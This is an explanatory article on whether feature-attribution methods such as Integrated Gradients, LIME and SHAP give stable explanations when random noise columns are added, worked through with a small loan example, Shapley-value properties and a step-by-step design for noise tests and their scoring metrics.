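# Do feature-attribution explanations stay stable when noise features are added?

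## What is a feature attribution, and what is an added noise feature?

A machine-learning model takes inputs, called features, and returns a prediction. A feature attribution is a set of scores, one per feature, meant to measure how much each feature contributed to that prediction. Feature attribution is the most common approach in explainable AI, the field concerned with making the output of complicated models understandable to people. Some methods score the features once for the whole model. Others, called local methods, score them separately for each prediction, for example to explain why a particular applicant was refused or why a particular scan came back positive.

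The scores can help catch a model that is right for bad reasons. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, trained a classifier to tell newsgroup posts about atheism from posts about Christianity. It was right on 94% of the posts held back for testing. But the attributions gave high scores to words like "Posting" and "Host", which have nothing to do with either subject. "Posting" occurred in 22% of the training examples, and 99% of those were in the atheism class.

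Attribution methods can go wrong too, and Kiourti, Singh and colleagues (2025) point out in *Rethinking Robustness* that the correct scores are often unavailable for comparison. Adding a column of random numbers makes one small part of that comparison possible, because whoever added the column knows that it carries no information.

### A loan model with a random column

Suppose a lender has records on four past borrowers (money in thousands):

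| Borrower | Income | Debt | Age | Random number | Repaid? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60 | 10 | 45 | 0.31 | yes |
| B | 30 | 20 | 29 | −1.12 | no |
| C | 48 | 5 | 37 | 0.84 | yes |
| D | 42 | 25 | 49 | −0.03 | no |

The last column is the label, which the model has to predict. Suppose the lender's model calculates a borrower's points as 2 × income − 3 × debt + age. Borrower A gets 135 points. A borrower with the average income (45), debt (15) and age (40) gets 85, so an explanation of A's result has to account for the 50-point difference.

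The random number is an added noise feature, an input that a tester puts into the data and that carries no information about the label. Here the tester used shifted noise, drawn from a bell curve centered on zero, so its values look nothing like incomes or ages. The tester could also have used matched noise by shuffling a copy of the income column, which would give each borrower somebody else's income, a plausible number with no bearing on repayment.

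If the model is still the formula above, a score of zero seems right for A's random number, because the formula does not use it. But if the lender retrained the model on all four columns, the new formula might include an extra term, 4 × the random number. That term would add 4 × 0.31 = 1.24 points to A's total, so a score of zero would misdescribe the model, even if the column is useless for predicting repayment.

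### How the methods compute their scores

**Input gradients.** The score of a feature is the slope of the model's output with respect to that feature, at the input in question:

$$\phi_i(x) = \frac{\partial f(x)}{\partial x_i}$$

For the original loan formula, the slopes are 2, −3, 1 and, for the random number, 0. Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, applied the idea to image classifiers. They reasoned that a straight-line approximation describes the network well enough close to a given image, and that the size of each slope shows which pixels need to change least to move the output most. The weakness is that a slope describes the function only near one input. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, give the example of a function that rises from 0 to 1 as its single input goes from 0 to 1 and is flat after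 that. At an input of 2 the slope is zero, although that input is the only reason the output is 1.

**Integrated Gradients.** Sundararajan, Taly and Yan's remedy was to pick a baseline input $x'$ that stands for the absence of information, walk in a straight line from it to the real input, and add up the slopes on the way:

$$\mathrm{IG}_i(x) = (x_i - x'_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial f\big(x' + \alpha(x - x')\big)}{\partial x_i}\,d\alpha$$

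The scores sum to the difference between the output at the input and the output at the baseline, a property called completeness. With the average borrower as baseline, A's income scores 30, debt 15, age 5 and the random number 0, which makes 50. With a baseline of all zeros, the scores are 120, −30, 45 and 0. Debt's score changes sign because a debt of 10 is better than the average of 15 but worse than no debt. For images the usual baseline is a black picture, and *Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks* (2017) notes that a pixel may then be black either because it is missing or because the object is black. The 2017 paper that introduced Integrated Gradients also argued that it is the only method of its kind to satisfy certain axioms. Counterexamples to those claims have since appeared, and *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated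 Gradients Attribution Method* (Lundstrom and Razaviyayn, 2023) establishes uniqueness under other sets of axioms.

**Feature ablation.** Here the tester replaces one feature with a stand-in value $b_i$ and records how far the output falls:

$$\phi_i(x) = f(x) - f(x \text{ with } x_i \text{ set to } b_i)$$

Replacing A's income with the average lowers the total by 30 points, so income scores 30. *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks* (2013) did the same to images by covering up parts of them. The replacement can be a single value or an average over many values taken from the data, as *On the Robustness of Removal-Based Feature Attributions* (Lin, Covert and Lee, 2023) describes. Ablation can miss a feature's influence when another feature has the same effect. If a model approves anybody with a high income or a guarantor, then for an applicant with both, removing either one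 changes nothing and both score zero. The name is also ambiguous, because *Explaining by Removing* (Covert, Lundberg and Lee, 2020) uses "feature ablation" to mean training a second model without the feature, which takes much more computation than replacing a value.

**LIME.** The method of Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin treats the model as a black box. It makes many altered copies of the input by switching features on and off at random, asks the model for its output on each copy, and fits a simple linear model $g$ to the answers. The simple model is called a surrogate, and its weights are the attribution. Copies close to the original count for more in the fit, which minimises

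$$\sum_{z} \pi_x(z)\,\big(f(z) - g(z')\big)^2, \qquad \pi_x(z) = \exp\!\big(-D(x,z)^2/\sigma^2\big)$$

where $z'$ is the list of on/off switches for the copy $z$, $D$ is a distance and $\sigma$ sets how quickly the weight falls off. In a text, "off" means deleting the word; in an image, greying out a patch. For tables, by Covert and colleagues' account, LIME draws a replacement value from some distribution. The copies are random, so two runs on the same borrower give somewhat different weights.

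**Shapley values and SHAP.** The Shapley value comes from game theory, where it divides a joint payoff among the players who earned it. Let the features arrive one at a time, credit each with the change in output when it arrives, and average over every possible order of arrival. Written out for a set of features $F$:

$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq F \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(|F|-|S|-1)!}{|F|!}\,\big[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\big]$$

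Here $v(S)$ is the model's average output if only the features in $S$ were known. In the guarantor example, whichever feature arrives first gets all the credit, so each gets half on average. An exact calculation needs every subset of features, and each new feature doubles the number of subsets. Lundberg and Lee (2017) therefore proposed SHAP, a family of methods for estimating the values, in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*. Kernel SHAP, the version that works on any model, is LIME's regression with the weights $\pi$ chosen so that the solution gives the Shapley values. For a linear model with independent features, each Shapley value is simply the coefficient times the feature's distance from its average, which gives A the same 30, 15, 5 and 0 as before.

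SHAP has two variants, which differ in how they fill in the unknown features. The interventional variant draws their values from the data regardless of the known features, while the observational variant draws values that fit the known ones. *True to the Model or True to the Data?* (Chen, Janizek and colleagues, 2020) shows how this choice can change the scores. It describes a linear model trained on survey data from 25,535 people to predict death within five years from age, income, blood pressure and waist circumference. Both variants were then used to score body mass index, which was not an input to the model. The interventional variant gave it a score of zero. The observational variant gave it some of the credit because it is correlated with the model's inputs, and the scores of those inputs shrank. A column of independent random numbers should not cause this problem, because it does not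 help predict the other features.

These methods can disagree about real features even without added noise. Sundararajan and colleagues consider a model that outputs the smaller of two inputs, with a baseline of zero for both and actual values of 1 and 3. Integrated Gradients attributes the whole change in output to the first input, while the Shapley value splits it evenly between the two. The researchers call it "somewhat subjective" to prefer one answer. A noise column is appealing partly because the right answer for it is often much less subjective.

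Many noise tests use graph neural networks. The input to these networks is a set of nodes joined by links, such as papers joined by citations, with a list of features for each node. Each layer updates a node with information from its neighbours, so a prediction about one node can depend on the features of another.

### Irrelevant to the label, or ignored by the model

"Irrelevant" has two meanings, and the loan example needs both. A feature is irrelevant to the label if it is statistically independent of what the model has to predict. A feature is ignored by the model if changing it never changes the output. The tester guarantees that the noise feature is irrelevant to the label by drawing its values at random, but whether the model ignores it depends on how the model computes its output.

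Trained models do use random columns. scikit-learn's *Permutation Importance vs Random Forest Feature Importance (MDI)*, a page of documentation for a popular Python library, adds two of them to the passenger list of the Titanic and trains a random forest, a large collection of decision trees, to predict who survived. The forest gets every training passenger right and 81.4% of the others. Shuffling the random columns hardly affects its accuracy on new passengers. On the training passengers the same shuffling matters noticeably more, because the forest had used the random numbers to memorise individual people. When the trees have to keep at least 20 passengers in each final group, training accuracy drops to 81.0%, test accuracy rises to 83.2%, and the random columns lose importance. (These are importances for the whole model, not for single predictions.)

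How much added noise harms a model depends on the kind of model. Cherepanova, Levin and colleagues (2023), in *A Performance-Driven Benchmark for Feature Selection in Tabular Deep Learning*, added columns of Gaussian noise to real tables. Plain neural networks overfit to the noise more than XGBoost, a method based on decision trees, did, while a transformer built for tables held up about as well as XGBoost. On a dataset of eye movements, with half the columns random, the plain network reached an accuracy of 0.538, compared with 0.590 when it used only columns selected by XGBoost's importance scores. However, *Getting Better from Worse* (2020) reports that extra noise columns often improve the accuracy of tree ensembles on new data. When that happens, features independent of the label can pass a test of statistical significance.

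A model can also have a good reason to use a feature that is irrelevant to the label. Haufe, Wilming and colleagues (2024), in *Explainable AI needs formalization*, describe a disease that depends on blood pressure but not on age. Because blood pressure rises with age, a good model subtracts the part that age explains. Statisticians call age a suppressor variable in this case. *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables* (2023) gives an example with two features, where the first is signal plus disturbance and the second is the disturbance alone. Weights of 1 and −1 recover the signal exactly, so the model needs the second feature even though that feature predicts nothing by itself.

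Haufe and colleagues list gradients, Integrated Gradients, LIME and SHAP among the methods that give suppressors a score. They count this as a failing, since a doctor may read a high score for age as evidence that age is associated with the disease. The score is still correct as a description of the model's formula, because changing age alone changes the output. An independently drawn noise column is a simpler case than a suppressor, which has to be related to some other input, because the noise is related to the other columns only through chance patterns in the training sample.

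### Other tests called robustness

Antwarg, Miller and colleagues (2019), in *Explaining Anomalies Detected by Autoencoders Using SHAP*, added noise features to their data and checked whether the explanations used them. They called the property they were testing robustness, but most of the literature uses that word for something else. Vascotto, Rodriguez and colleagues (2024), in *When Can You Trust Your Explanations?*, distinguish robustness to small changes in the input, to changes in the model, and to the settings of the explanation method.

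The best-known test shakes the values of the real features slightly: A's income becomes 60.1 instead of 60, and the scores should barely move. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola (2018), in *On the Robustness of Interpretability Methods*, measure this by the largest ratio of change in explanation to change in input that they can find nearby,

$$\max_{\tilde{x}\ \text{near}\ x} \frac{\lVert \phi(x) - \phi(\tilde{x}) \rVert}{\lVert x - \tilde{x} \rVert}$$

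and in one case they found two nearly identical photographs of a dog, with class probabilities of 0.7308 and 0.7307, whose gradient maps looked remarkably different. The measure is still in use: *FRInGe* (2026) computes a version of it from ten random shakes of at most 0.02 per input value. Kiourti and colleagues object that a small shake may alter the prediction as well, and then the explanation ought to change. In their example, uniform noise of up to 0.05 per pixel caused the model to misclassify about half of the altered images, and noise of up to 0.06 raised that to 85%. They would compare explanations only between inputs that get nearly the same output.

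Tests of an explanation method's settings change neither the model nor the borrower's data. For example, *Target-Model Skill in Explainable AI* (2026) varies how the altered copies for a LIME-style explanation are made. It shuffles the numerical columns, the categorical columns or all columns among the 150 nearest training examples, then compares the resulting weights across 250 predictions.

Adding a noise feature differs from both because it increases the number of inputs. A method can pass a shake test and still fail a noise test. For example, a useless method that gave every column 12.5 points for every borrower would pass every shake test, but it would give the random number a quarter of the credit.

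A noise test can check whether the noise scores low, as Antwarg and colleagues did, and whether the real features keep the scores they had before the noise was added. A method might correctly score A's random number zero but still move income from 30 to 22 and debt from 15 to 23, which a tester who looked only at the noise column would miss. For a method with completeness, the two checks are linked. As long as the model and the baseline stay the same, the scores must add up to 50, so if the random number gets 6, the scores for income, debt and age must fall by 6 in total. Gradients and ablation have no fixed total, so the noise can pick up a score while every real feature keeps its own.

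## Should an explanation stay the same when noise features are added?

An explanation of borrower A's result describes how the lender's formula got from 85 points to 135. If the model stays the same, adding random numbers to the files does not change that calculation, so the explanation should not change either. If the lender retrains the model and gets a different formula, then by the same reasoning the explanation should change too.

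### Two properties for a fixed model

If a model $f(x)$ gains a noise column $r$ but ignores it, the new model is $f^+(x, r) = f(x)$. The dummy property requires that a feature the model ignores get a score of exactly zero, so $r$ must get zero. Sundararajan and Najmi (2019) call this property a natural requirement in *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation*.

The null-player-out property comes from game theory, where a null player is someone who adds nothing to any group they join. In *Null Players Out?*, Derks and Haller (1999) studied rules for dividing a payoff under which removing a null player leaves everyone else's share unchanged. For attributions, the property requires each real feature to have the same score under $f^+$ as under $f$.

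For a method that satisfies completeness, null-player-out implies the dummy property, as Haller and Derks (1999) point out for games in *Weighted nucleoli*. If removing the null player changes neither the total nor any other player's share, the null player's share must have been zero. The dummy property does not, however, imply null-player-out.

Shapley values have both properties. Take the model $f = 2a + 4ab$ at $a = b = 1$, with a baseline of 0 for both features. The output is 6 at the input and 0 at the baseline. If $a$ arrives first it adds 2, and $b$ then adds 4. If $b$ arrives first it adds nothing, and $a$ then adds 6. On average $a$ gets 4 and $b$ gets 2. With an ignored column $r$ there are six orders instead of two:

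| Order of arrival | Credit to a | Credit to b | Credit to r |
|---|---|---|---|
| a, b, r | 2 | 4 | 0 |
| a, r, b | 2 | 4 | 0 |
| r, a, b | 2 | 4 | 0 |
| b, a, r | 6 | 0 | 0 |
| b, r, a | 6 | 0 | 0 |
| r, b, a | 6 | 0 | 0 |
| Average | 4 | 2 | 0 |

The general proof uses the same reasoning as the table. With $n$ real features and one ignored column, the column can go in $n+1$ places in any given order of the real features. Deleting it from a random order of all $n+1$ therefore leaves a random order of the other $n$, with each order equally likely. Deleting it also doesn't change the real features' marginal contributions, because a group has the same value with or without the ignored column. Each real feature's average contribution therefore stays the same.

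Laberge and Pequignot (2022), in *Understanding Interventional TreeSHAP*, prove the same thing from the formula. Let $W(k,d) = k!\,(d-k-1)!/d!$ be the weight that a group of $k$ features gets when there are $d$ features in all. Once the ignored column has joined, each group of real features occurs both without it and with it, and the two weights add up to the old one:

$$W(k,d) + W(k+1,d) = W(k,d-1)$$

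Repeating the step covers any number of ignored columns.

A rule that divides the total equally has neither the dummy property nor null-player-out. It gives $a$ and $b$ 3 each, but when $r$ joins, all three features get 2. Game theorists take this rule seriously, and van den Brink (2007), in *Null or Nullifying Players*, traces the difference between it and the Shapley value to how each treats players like $r$. Another rule adds up a feature's marginal contributions to every possible group instead of averaging them, which gives $a$ a score of 8 and $b$ 4. When $r$ joins, every group of real features occurs twice, so the scores double to 16 and 8, while $r$ correctly gets zero. This rule therefore has the dummy property but not null-player-out.

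The property also saves computation. A tree ensemble adds up the outputs of many decision trees, and each tree usually splits on only some of the features. Filom, Miroshnikov and colleagues (2023), in *On marginal feature attributions of tree-based models*, use the two properties to leave the other features out of each tree's calculation. With 100 features and trees that split on at most six, the calculation for each tree covers at most 64 subsets of features instead of about $10^{30}$.

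Other methods pass too, at least when their scores are computed exactly. Integrated Gradients also gives 4 and 2 in the example, while input gradients and feature ablation both give 6 and 4. None of these scores changes when $r$ is added, because neither the slopes nor the outputs depend on $r$. So it is fair to require stability from a method on a fixed model, but we can't use stability to decide whether 4 and 2 is a better explanation than 6 and 4.

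### Marginal and conditional Shapley values

The proof took for granted that a feature which the model ignores is a null player in the game. That depends on how the value function $v$ fills in the features that are not yet known. The interventional variant of SHAP, also called the marginal Shapley value, and the observational variant, also called the conditional one, use

$$v_{\text{marg}}(S) = \mathbb{E}\big[f(x_S, X_{\bar S})\big], \qquad v_{\text{cond}}(S) = \mathbb{E}\big[f(X) \mid X_S = x_S\big]$$

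where $S$ is the set of known features and $\bar S$ the rest. Only the conditional version fits the unknown features to the known ones.

Under the marginal version, a feature the model ignores is always a null player, because changing its value doesn't change the model's output. But under the conditional version, that value can still carry information about features the model uses. *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI* (Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum, 2019) gives the simplest case. The model is $f(x_1, x_2) = x_1$, where $x_1$ is 0 or 1 with equal probability and $x_2$ always equals $x_1$. The conditional score of $x_2$ is $x_1/2 - 1/4$, while its marginal score is zero.

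At $x_1 = 1$ the output is ½ above its average. If $x_1$ is the only column, it gets the whole ½. Adding the copy changes the conditional scores to ¼ each, although the model is unchanged and ignores the copy, so both properties fail. Kumar, Venkatasubramanian and colleagues (2020), in *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures*, object to conditional scores partly for this reason. The scores have to add up to a fixed total, so someone has to choose which columns count as players, and that choice can change the explanation.

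Janzing and colleagues argue that this does not contradict the theorem that the Shapley value gives null players nothing, because the theorem is about $v$, and $v_{\text{cond}}$ depends on $x_2$ even though $f$ does not. Gevaert and Saeys (2024), in *Unifying Attribution-Based Explanations Using Functional Decomposition*, therefore propose "functional" axioms, which are requirements on how scores relate to the model itself.

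An added noise feature escapes the problem if it is independent of all the real features taken together, because then

$$\mathbb{E}\big[f(X) \mid X_S = x_S,\, r\big] = \mathbb{E}\big[f(X) \mid X_S = x_S\big]$$

and the noise is a null player in the conditional game too. Filom and colleagues prove this as a lemma. A noise column that is correlated with real columns has no such protection, and a non-zero conditional score for it is not an error in the calculation.

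In practice the conditional averages have to come from a finite table, and a crude estimate can undo the guarantee. Sundararajan and Najmi consider simply averaging over the matching rows. No other borrower in the loan table has borrower A's income of 60, debt of 10 or age of 45, so whichever feature comes first singles out A and gets all 50 points. Income, debt and age therefore get 16.7 each when averaged over the orders. Once the random number joins, the points are again split equally, with 12.5 for each of the four columns.

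Sundararajan and Najmi tried counting values as matches when they lay within 0.1 or 0.2 standard deviations of each other. The two settings gave different scores, and they saw no clear way to choose between them. They also trained a linear model on data from 442 diabetes patients, and the model used only three of the ten features. The conditional method gave scores to the other seven as well, whereas a version that replaces missing features with baseline values gave them zero. (Some of that credit may reflect real correlations between the features.)

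### True to the model or true to the data

Chen and colleagues call marginal scores "true to the model" and conditional scores "true to the data", and argue that the choice between them should depend on how the scores will be used. They tested each type of score on a task that suited it.

In the first task, they trained a model on data from LendingClub, a peer-to-peer lending site, to predict which borrowers would default. For each applicant, they ranked the features by Shapley value and set up to ten of them to the average, one at a time in that order. The predicted risk fell much faster when they followed the marginal ranking. This result is nearly guaranteed, because in a linear model a feature's marginal score is the change that comes from setting it to the average. But an applicant who wants to know what would change the bank's decision is asking about that change. Filom and colleagues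 note that US law requires lenders to tell rejected applicants the main factors in the decision. It would be odd to name a factor that the model never used.

For the second task, Chen and colleagues used measurements of 1,000 genes from leukaemia patients and simulated a drug response by adding up 40 of the genes plus noise. They fitted a Lasso, a linear model that tends to pick one feature from a correlated group and drop the others. Conditional scores recovered more of the 40 true genes because they spread credit to correlated genes that the Lasso had dropped. A biologist looking for genes to study further doesn't particularly care which of several similar genes one model kept. However, marginal scores did about as well when the researchers switched to an Elastic Net, a linear model that spreads its weights over correlated features. Fitting it took seconds, compared with six hours for the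 conditional calculation. So even here, it is unclear whether changing the explanation method is the right way to fix the problem.

Janzing and colleagues think that marginal scores are right in general. They distinguish a borrower's actual income from the number someone types into the lender's computer. Actual income may be related to age and debt in complicated ways, but anyone can change the typed income without changing the typed age or debt. The typed numbers cause the model's output, and the marginal average is the effect of setting some of them. On this view, conditional scores confuse the model's behavior with how income, age and debt are related in the world.

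The usual objection to marginal scores is that they test the model on impossible inputs, such as a 20-year-old with 30 years of work experience. The training data may contain nothing similar to these inputs, so the model's output on them can be more or less arbitrary. Those outputs are still part of the model's behavior, but perhaps nobody needs them explained.

The two sides also disagree about fairness. Sundararajan and Najmi worry that when a model does not use a prohibited feature, a conditional score might still lead an auditor to believe that it does. Chen and colleagues argue that the same behaviour can be an advantage, since a model may discriminate through correlated features after its developer has removed the sensitive one, and conditional scores can reveal this. Both are right about the cases they describe. The choice is still unsettled, and *Statistical and Structural Approaches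 to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) still describes it as a source of controversy.

Testing a fixed model with independent noise avoids most of this dispute. The noise feature's correct score is zero under either view, and varying the noise does not create impossible inputs because any random number can occur with any borrower. With correlated noise, the tester has to choose one of the two views before defining what counts as a failure.

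### When the model is retrained

Suppose that the model $2a + 4ab$ is retrained with a noise column $r$ and becomes $1.8a + 3.6ab + 0.6r$. At $a = b = r = 1$ the output is still 6, but the Shapley values of $a$, $b$ and $r$ change from 4, 2 and 0 to 3.6, 1.8 and 0.6. A method that kept reporting the old values would be describing the original model. The null-player-out property does not apply, because $r$ is no longer a null player.

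Switching to conditional scores does not help. In the lender's retrained formula, the random number scores 1.24 for borrower A under both variants, because the column is independent of the others. An explanation that is true to the data, in Chen and colleagues' sense, still explains the model's output, so it can give a nonzero score to a feature that is useless for predicting the label.

Some noise tests nevertheless assume that noise features should get zero attribution after retraining. In *GraphSVX*, Duval and Malliaros (2021) added 20% more features, all noise, to two citation networks, trained new graph neural networks and counted how many noise features appeared in the explanations. They reasoned that "since features are noisy, they are not used by the GNN model". That claim needs separate evidence, because the random forest trained on the Titanic passengers did use its random columns.

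Sengupta, Maharjan and colleagues (2026) argue in *Reliable Explanations or Random Noise?* that an explanation should barely change, even across retraining, when the update barely changes the predictions. Otherwise people who rely on a forecasting system would keep getting new reasons for much the same forecast. They measure stability as $1/(1+\Delta)$, where $\Delta$ is the average distance between the explanations before and after the update, so 1 means perfect stability.

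This requirement can conflict with the dummy property. If a table lists income in both dollars and euros, one training run might put all the weight on the dollar column and the next might put it all on the euro column. Both models would give every real borrower the same output. Marginal scores would move all the credit from one column to the other. Conditional scores depend only on the model's outputs for realistic inputs, so they would split the credit evenly both times and credit a column that the model ignores. A method with the dummy property can give both models the same scores only if it gives both columns zero.

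The conflict is milder with independent noise. A model that uses the random number gives different outputs for otherwise identical borrowers, so its predictions have changed, if only slightly. Slight changes in a model's outputs change its Shapley values only slightly. If the outputs of two models never differ by more than $\varepsilon$, the scores of any feature differ by at most $2\varepsilon$, because each marginal contribution is the difference between two averaged outputs. (For marginal scores, the outputs must also be close on unrealistic inputs.) Gradients can change a lot even when the outputs barely change. Adding $0.01\sin(1000r)$ to a model changes its output by at most 0.01 but can give $r$ a slope of 10.

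It is therefore reasonable to expect an explanation to change no more than the model did, but a tester has to know how much the model changed. Kiourti and colleagues make a similar point about tests that perturb the inputs. They argue that the measured robustness of an attribution method should not depend on how well the model is trained, and that existing tests wrongly attribute the network's weaknesses to the method. Their own test compares inputs with nearly the same output, and they tried it on both well-trained and deliberately undertrained networks. However, a model can produce similar outputs for different reasons. Two borrowers can both get 135 points, one for a high income and the other for having no debt, and their explanations should differ. The principle still applies to noise features. If a forest has memorised random numbers, an attribution method should not be scored lower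 for showing that.

### Features that predict nothing but help anyway

*Scrutinizing XAI using linear ground-truth data with suppressor variables* (2021) argues that a feature the model uses should count as important only if it is also statistically related to the label, because readers will take a high score to mean that it is.

Suppressor variables are the hard case for this view. In the earlier example with two features, let the label be $y = z$, where $z$ is 1 or −1 with equal probability, and let the features be $a = z + d$ and $b = d$, where $d$ is the disturbance. The best model, $a - b$, uses $b$ even though $b$ is independent of the label.

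If $z = 1$ and $d = 3$, then $a = 4$, $b = 3$ and the output is 1. The marginal Shapley values are 4 and −3. If the disturbance is normally distributed with a standard deviation of 3, the conditional values are about 0.71 and 0.29. Both variants give $b$ a nonzero value, but with opposite signs. *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables* derives the general formulas and notes that a suppressor's weight can be more than twice that of the feature with the signal, so looking only at the top scores does not solve the problem.

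Martin and Haufe (2026), in *cc-Shapley*, describe how this could mislead a doctor. A patient takes a blood glucose test for diabetes after eating breakfast. In their simplified model, glucose is 85, plus 0.4 for each gram of carbohydrate eaten, plus 40 if the patient has diabetes, plus noise with a standard deviation of 10. Suppose two patients both measure 130. If the first ate 100 grams, the expected reading without diabetes is 125, so diabetes is very unlikely. If the second ate 20 grams, the expected reading without diabetes is 93, so diabetes is very likely. A good model therefore lowers its risk estimate when carbohydrate intake is high, and the Shapley values show a negative relevance for carbohydrates. A doctor who read this as a fact about diabetes would conclude that eating more carbohydrates protects against it.

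One remedy is to score each feature by its own association with the label. Carbohydrates then get a score of zero, but so do features that matter only in combination. For example, if the label is positive when exactly one of two fair coins lands heads, each coin is independent of the label even though the two together determine it. Martin and Haufe instead change the Shapley formula to treat the other features as if someone had set their values rather than observed them. This also gives carbohydrates zero, but it requires knowing which variables cause which.

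Another option is the activation pattern, which scores a feature by its covariance with the model's output. The model $a - b$ outputs $z$, and the disturbance is unrelated to $z$, so $b$ scores exactly zero. Noise that a model had overfitted would get a nonzero score. For example, if the lender's formula includes 4 × the random number, the random number covaries with the output.

Whether suppressors should get a score depends on whether the reader wants to know about the model or about the disease. Noise tests mostly avoid the question, because an independently drawn column cannot cancel a disturbance in another feature. Let $s_a$ and $s_b$ be the standard deviations of the disturbances in two features and $\rho$ their correlation, and let only $a$ contain the signal. The best weights are then in the ratio

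$$w_a : w_b = 1 : -\rho\,\frac{s_a}{s_b}$$

and when $\rho = 0$ the second feature gets no weight. More generally, if the noise is independent of the label and all the other features taken together, the best possible prediction is the same with it as without it. Independence from the label alone would not be enough, as both the suppressor and the coins show. A tester who draws random numbers without looking at the table gets the stronger kind of independence automatically.

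That describes the population the data come from, but a model learns from a sample. In the four rows of the loan table, the random number has, by chance, a correlation of 0.78 with income and 0.80 with repayment. Chance correlations shrink roughly with the square root of the number of rows, to about 0.01 for 10,000 borrowers. But strong ones become more likely as noise columns are added. With 100 rows and 1,000 random columns, the column that best matches the label will typically have a correlation of about a third with it, which a flexible model can pick up in training.

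## How is a noise-feature test built and scored?

The result of a noise test depends on both the attribution method and the test's setup, because a model can learn chance patterns in random columns. A typical test has eight steps.

1. Choose the data. On a real table, the tester knows only that the noise columns are irrelevant. Some of the original columns may be useless too, so a low score for one of them proves nothing. *Toward Explaining Large Language Models in Software Engineering Tasks* (2025), which tests a Shapley-based method on prompts for code-writing models, scores only the added noise for this reason. Shi, Kan and colleagues (2024), in *ChaosMining*, instead generated tables from 15 formulas with one to ten inputs each, so they also knew which features ought to score high.

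2. Make the noise. More noise columns give a poor attribution method more opportunities to fail, but they also give the model more chance correlations to learn. Mikriukov, Montavon and Höhne (2026), in *Uncertainty Gating for Cost-Aware Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, used up to ten noise features for each real one. The tester also has to pick a distribution, since shifted noise may stand out by its values alone.

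3. Append the noise or write it over a real column. Appending keeps all the real information. The new columns should go in random positions, because otherwise a method that favors the leftmost columns would look robust. Overwriting keeps the number of inputs the same but destroys a real feature, so after retraining the other features' scores ought to change, and only the noise column's score is easy to interpret. Antwarg and colleagues did it this way. Overwriting without retraining doesn't work. If the lender fills the income column with random incomes but keeps the old formula, the formula still multiplies that column by 2, and a score of zero would be wrong.

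4. Keep the model or retrain it. With a fixed model that ignores the independent noise, any nonzero score for it is an error of the method, whereas after retraining such a score may be correct. To keep a model fixed on a table, the tester can wrap it in a function that accepts the extra columns and discards them. Language models accept prompts of varying length, so a tester can add a sentence without retraining.

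5. Check that the model performs well. *GraphLIME* (2020) required a test accuracy above 80% and Duval and Malliaros one above 75%. This excludes models that have learned little besides noise. It also makes methods easier to compare, because Shi and colleagues found that every attribution method they tried did better when the model predicted better. But an accurate model may still use the noise. Duval and Malliaros also added whole noise nodes to their graphs and looked at how heavily one network weighted them. The average was 0.11, compared with 0.15 for ordinary nodes, which is lower but far from zero. A more direct check is to redraw the noise and record how much the model's outputs change.

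6. Explain a sample of cases, using the same cases for every method. Duval and Malliaros explained 50 and *GraphLIME* 200. The choice of cases can affect the result: Mikriukov and colleagues found that noise got a larger share of the attribution when the model was uncertain about its prediction. A tester who explains only confident predictions will probably get better results.

7. Score the explanations, either by the weight they give to the noise or by how much the real features' scores have moved.

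8. Repeat with new noise. Any single draw may happen to correlate with the label. Antwarg and colleagues redrew each noise feature five times. It also helps to retrain several times on the same noise, because this shows how much of the variation comes from training alone.

Testers can also check case by case whether the noise affected the output. In the study of code-writing models, for example, the researchers add a noise sentence about zebras navigating caves by sonar to a request for a sorting function. They keep a case only if the model's output is identical with and without the noise sentence, which is good evidence that the sentence did not affect the output when the rest of the prompt was present. However, a Shapley value also depends on the model's output when other parts of the prompt are missing. If only the zebra sentence is left, the model may well write about zebras. The sentence's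 exact Shapley value may then differ from zero, so a small nonzero score is not necessarily an error.

### Scores for the noise

Suppose the lender adds two noise columns, and a method's scores for borrower A change like this:

| | Income | Debt | Age | Noise 1 | Noise 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 30 | 15 | 5 | | |
| After | 24 | 14 | 3 | 8 | 1 |

Let $S$ be the set of real features, $Z$ the set of noise features, and $T_k$ the $k$ features with the largest absolute scores. The most common score in tests on graphs is the number of noise features in the top $k$:

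$$N_k = |T_k \cap Z|$$

The top three here are income, debt and Noise 1, so $N_3 = 1$. Because this count uses only the ranking, it is convenient for comparing methods whose scores are in different units, but it doesn't show how serious a mistake is. $N_3$ would still be 1 if Noise 1 had scored 800 instead of 8.

With a single noise feature, the tester can record its rank $r_j$ in each of $n$ explanations and calculate the mean reciprocal rank:

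$$\mathrm{MRR} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n}\frac{1}{r_j}$$

If the noise ranks third, fifth and second in three explanations, the mean reciprocal rank (MRR) is (1/3 + 1/5 + 1/2)/3 = 0.34. An explanation that leaves the noise out usually counts as zero. Lower is better here, unlike in search, where a high MRR means the right answer appears near the top. The measure depends mostly on the highest ranks. Moving the noise from first place to second lowers its reciprocal rank by 0.5, while moving it from tenth to twentieth lowers it by only 0.05.

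The share of total attribution on real features uses the sizes of the scores:

$$M = \frac{\sum_{i \in S}|\phi_i|}{\sum_{i \in S \cup Z}|\phi_i|}$$

In the example, this ratio is (24 + 14 + 3)/50 = 0.82. Mikriukov and colleagues call it the signal mass. *Do Feature Attribution Methods Correctly Attribute Features?* (Zhou, Booth and colleagues, 2021) uses the same ratio for any chosen set of features. The ratio uses absolute values so that noise scores of 5 and −5 don't cancel out.

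The signal mass and the top-$k$ count can lead to very different conclusions. If three real features score 20, 15 and 15 and 100 noise features score 0.5 each, the top three contain no noise, but the noise features have half of the total attribution. Which measure matters more depends on what the reader sees. For example, someone shown only the top three reasons for a refusal won't notice the attribution given to noise.

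When the tester knows exactly which features determine the label, $S$ can stand for just those features. The overlap of the top $k$ with them, where $k$ is their true number, is

$$P = \frac{|T_k \cap S|}{k}, \qquad k = |S|$$

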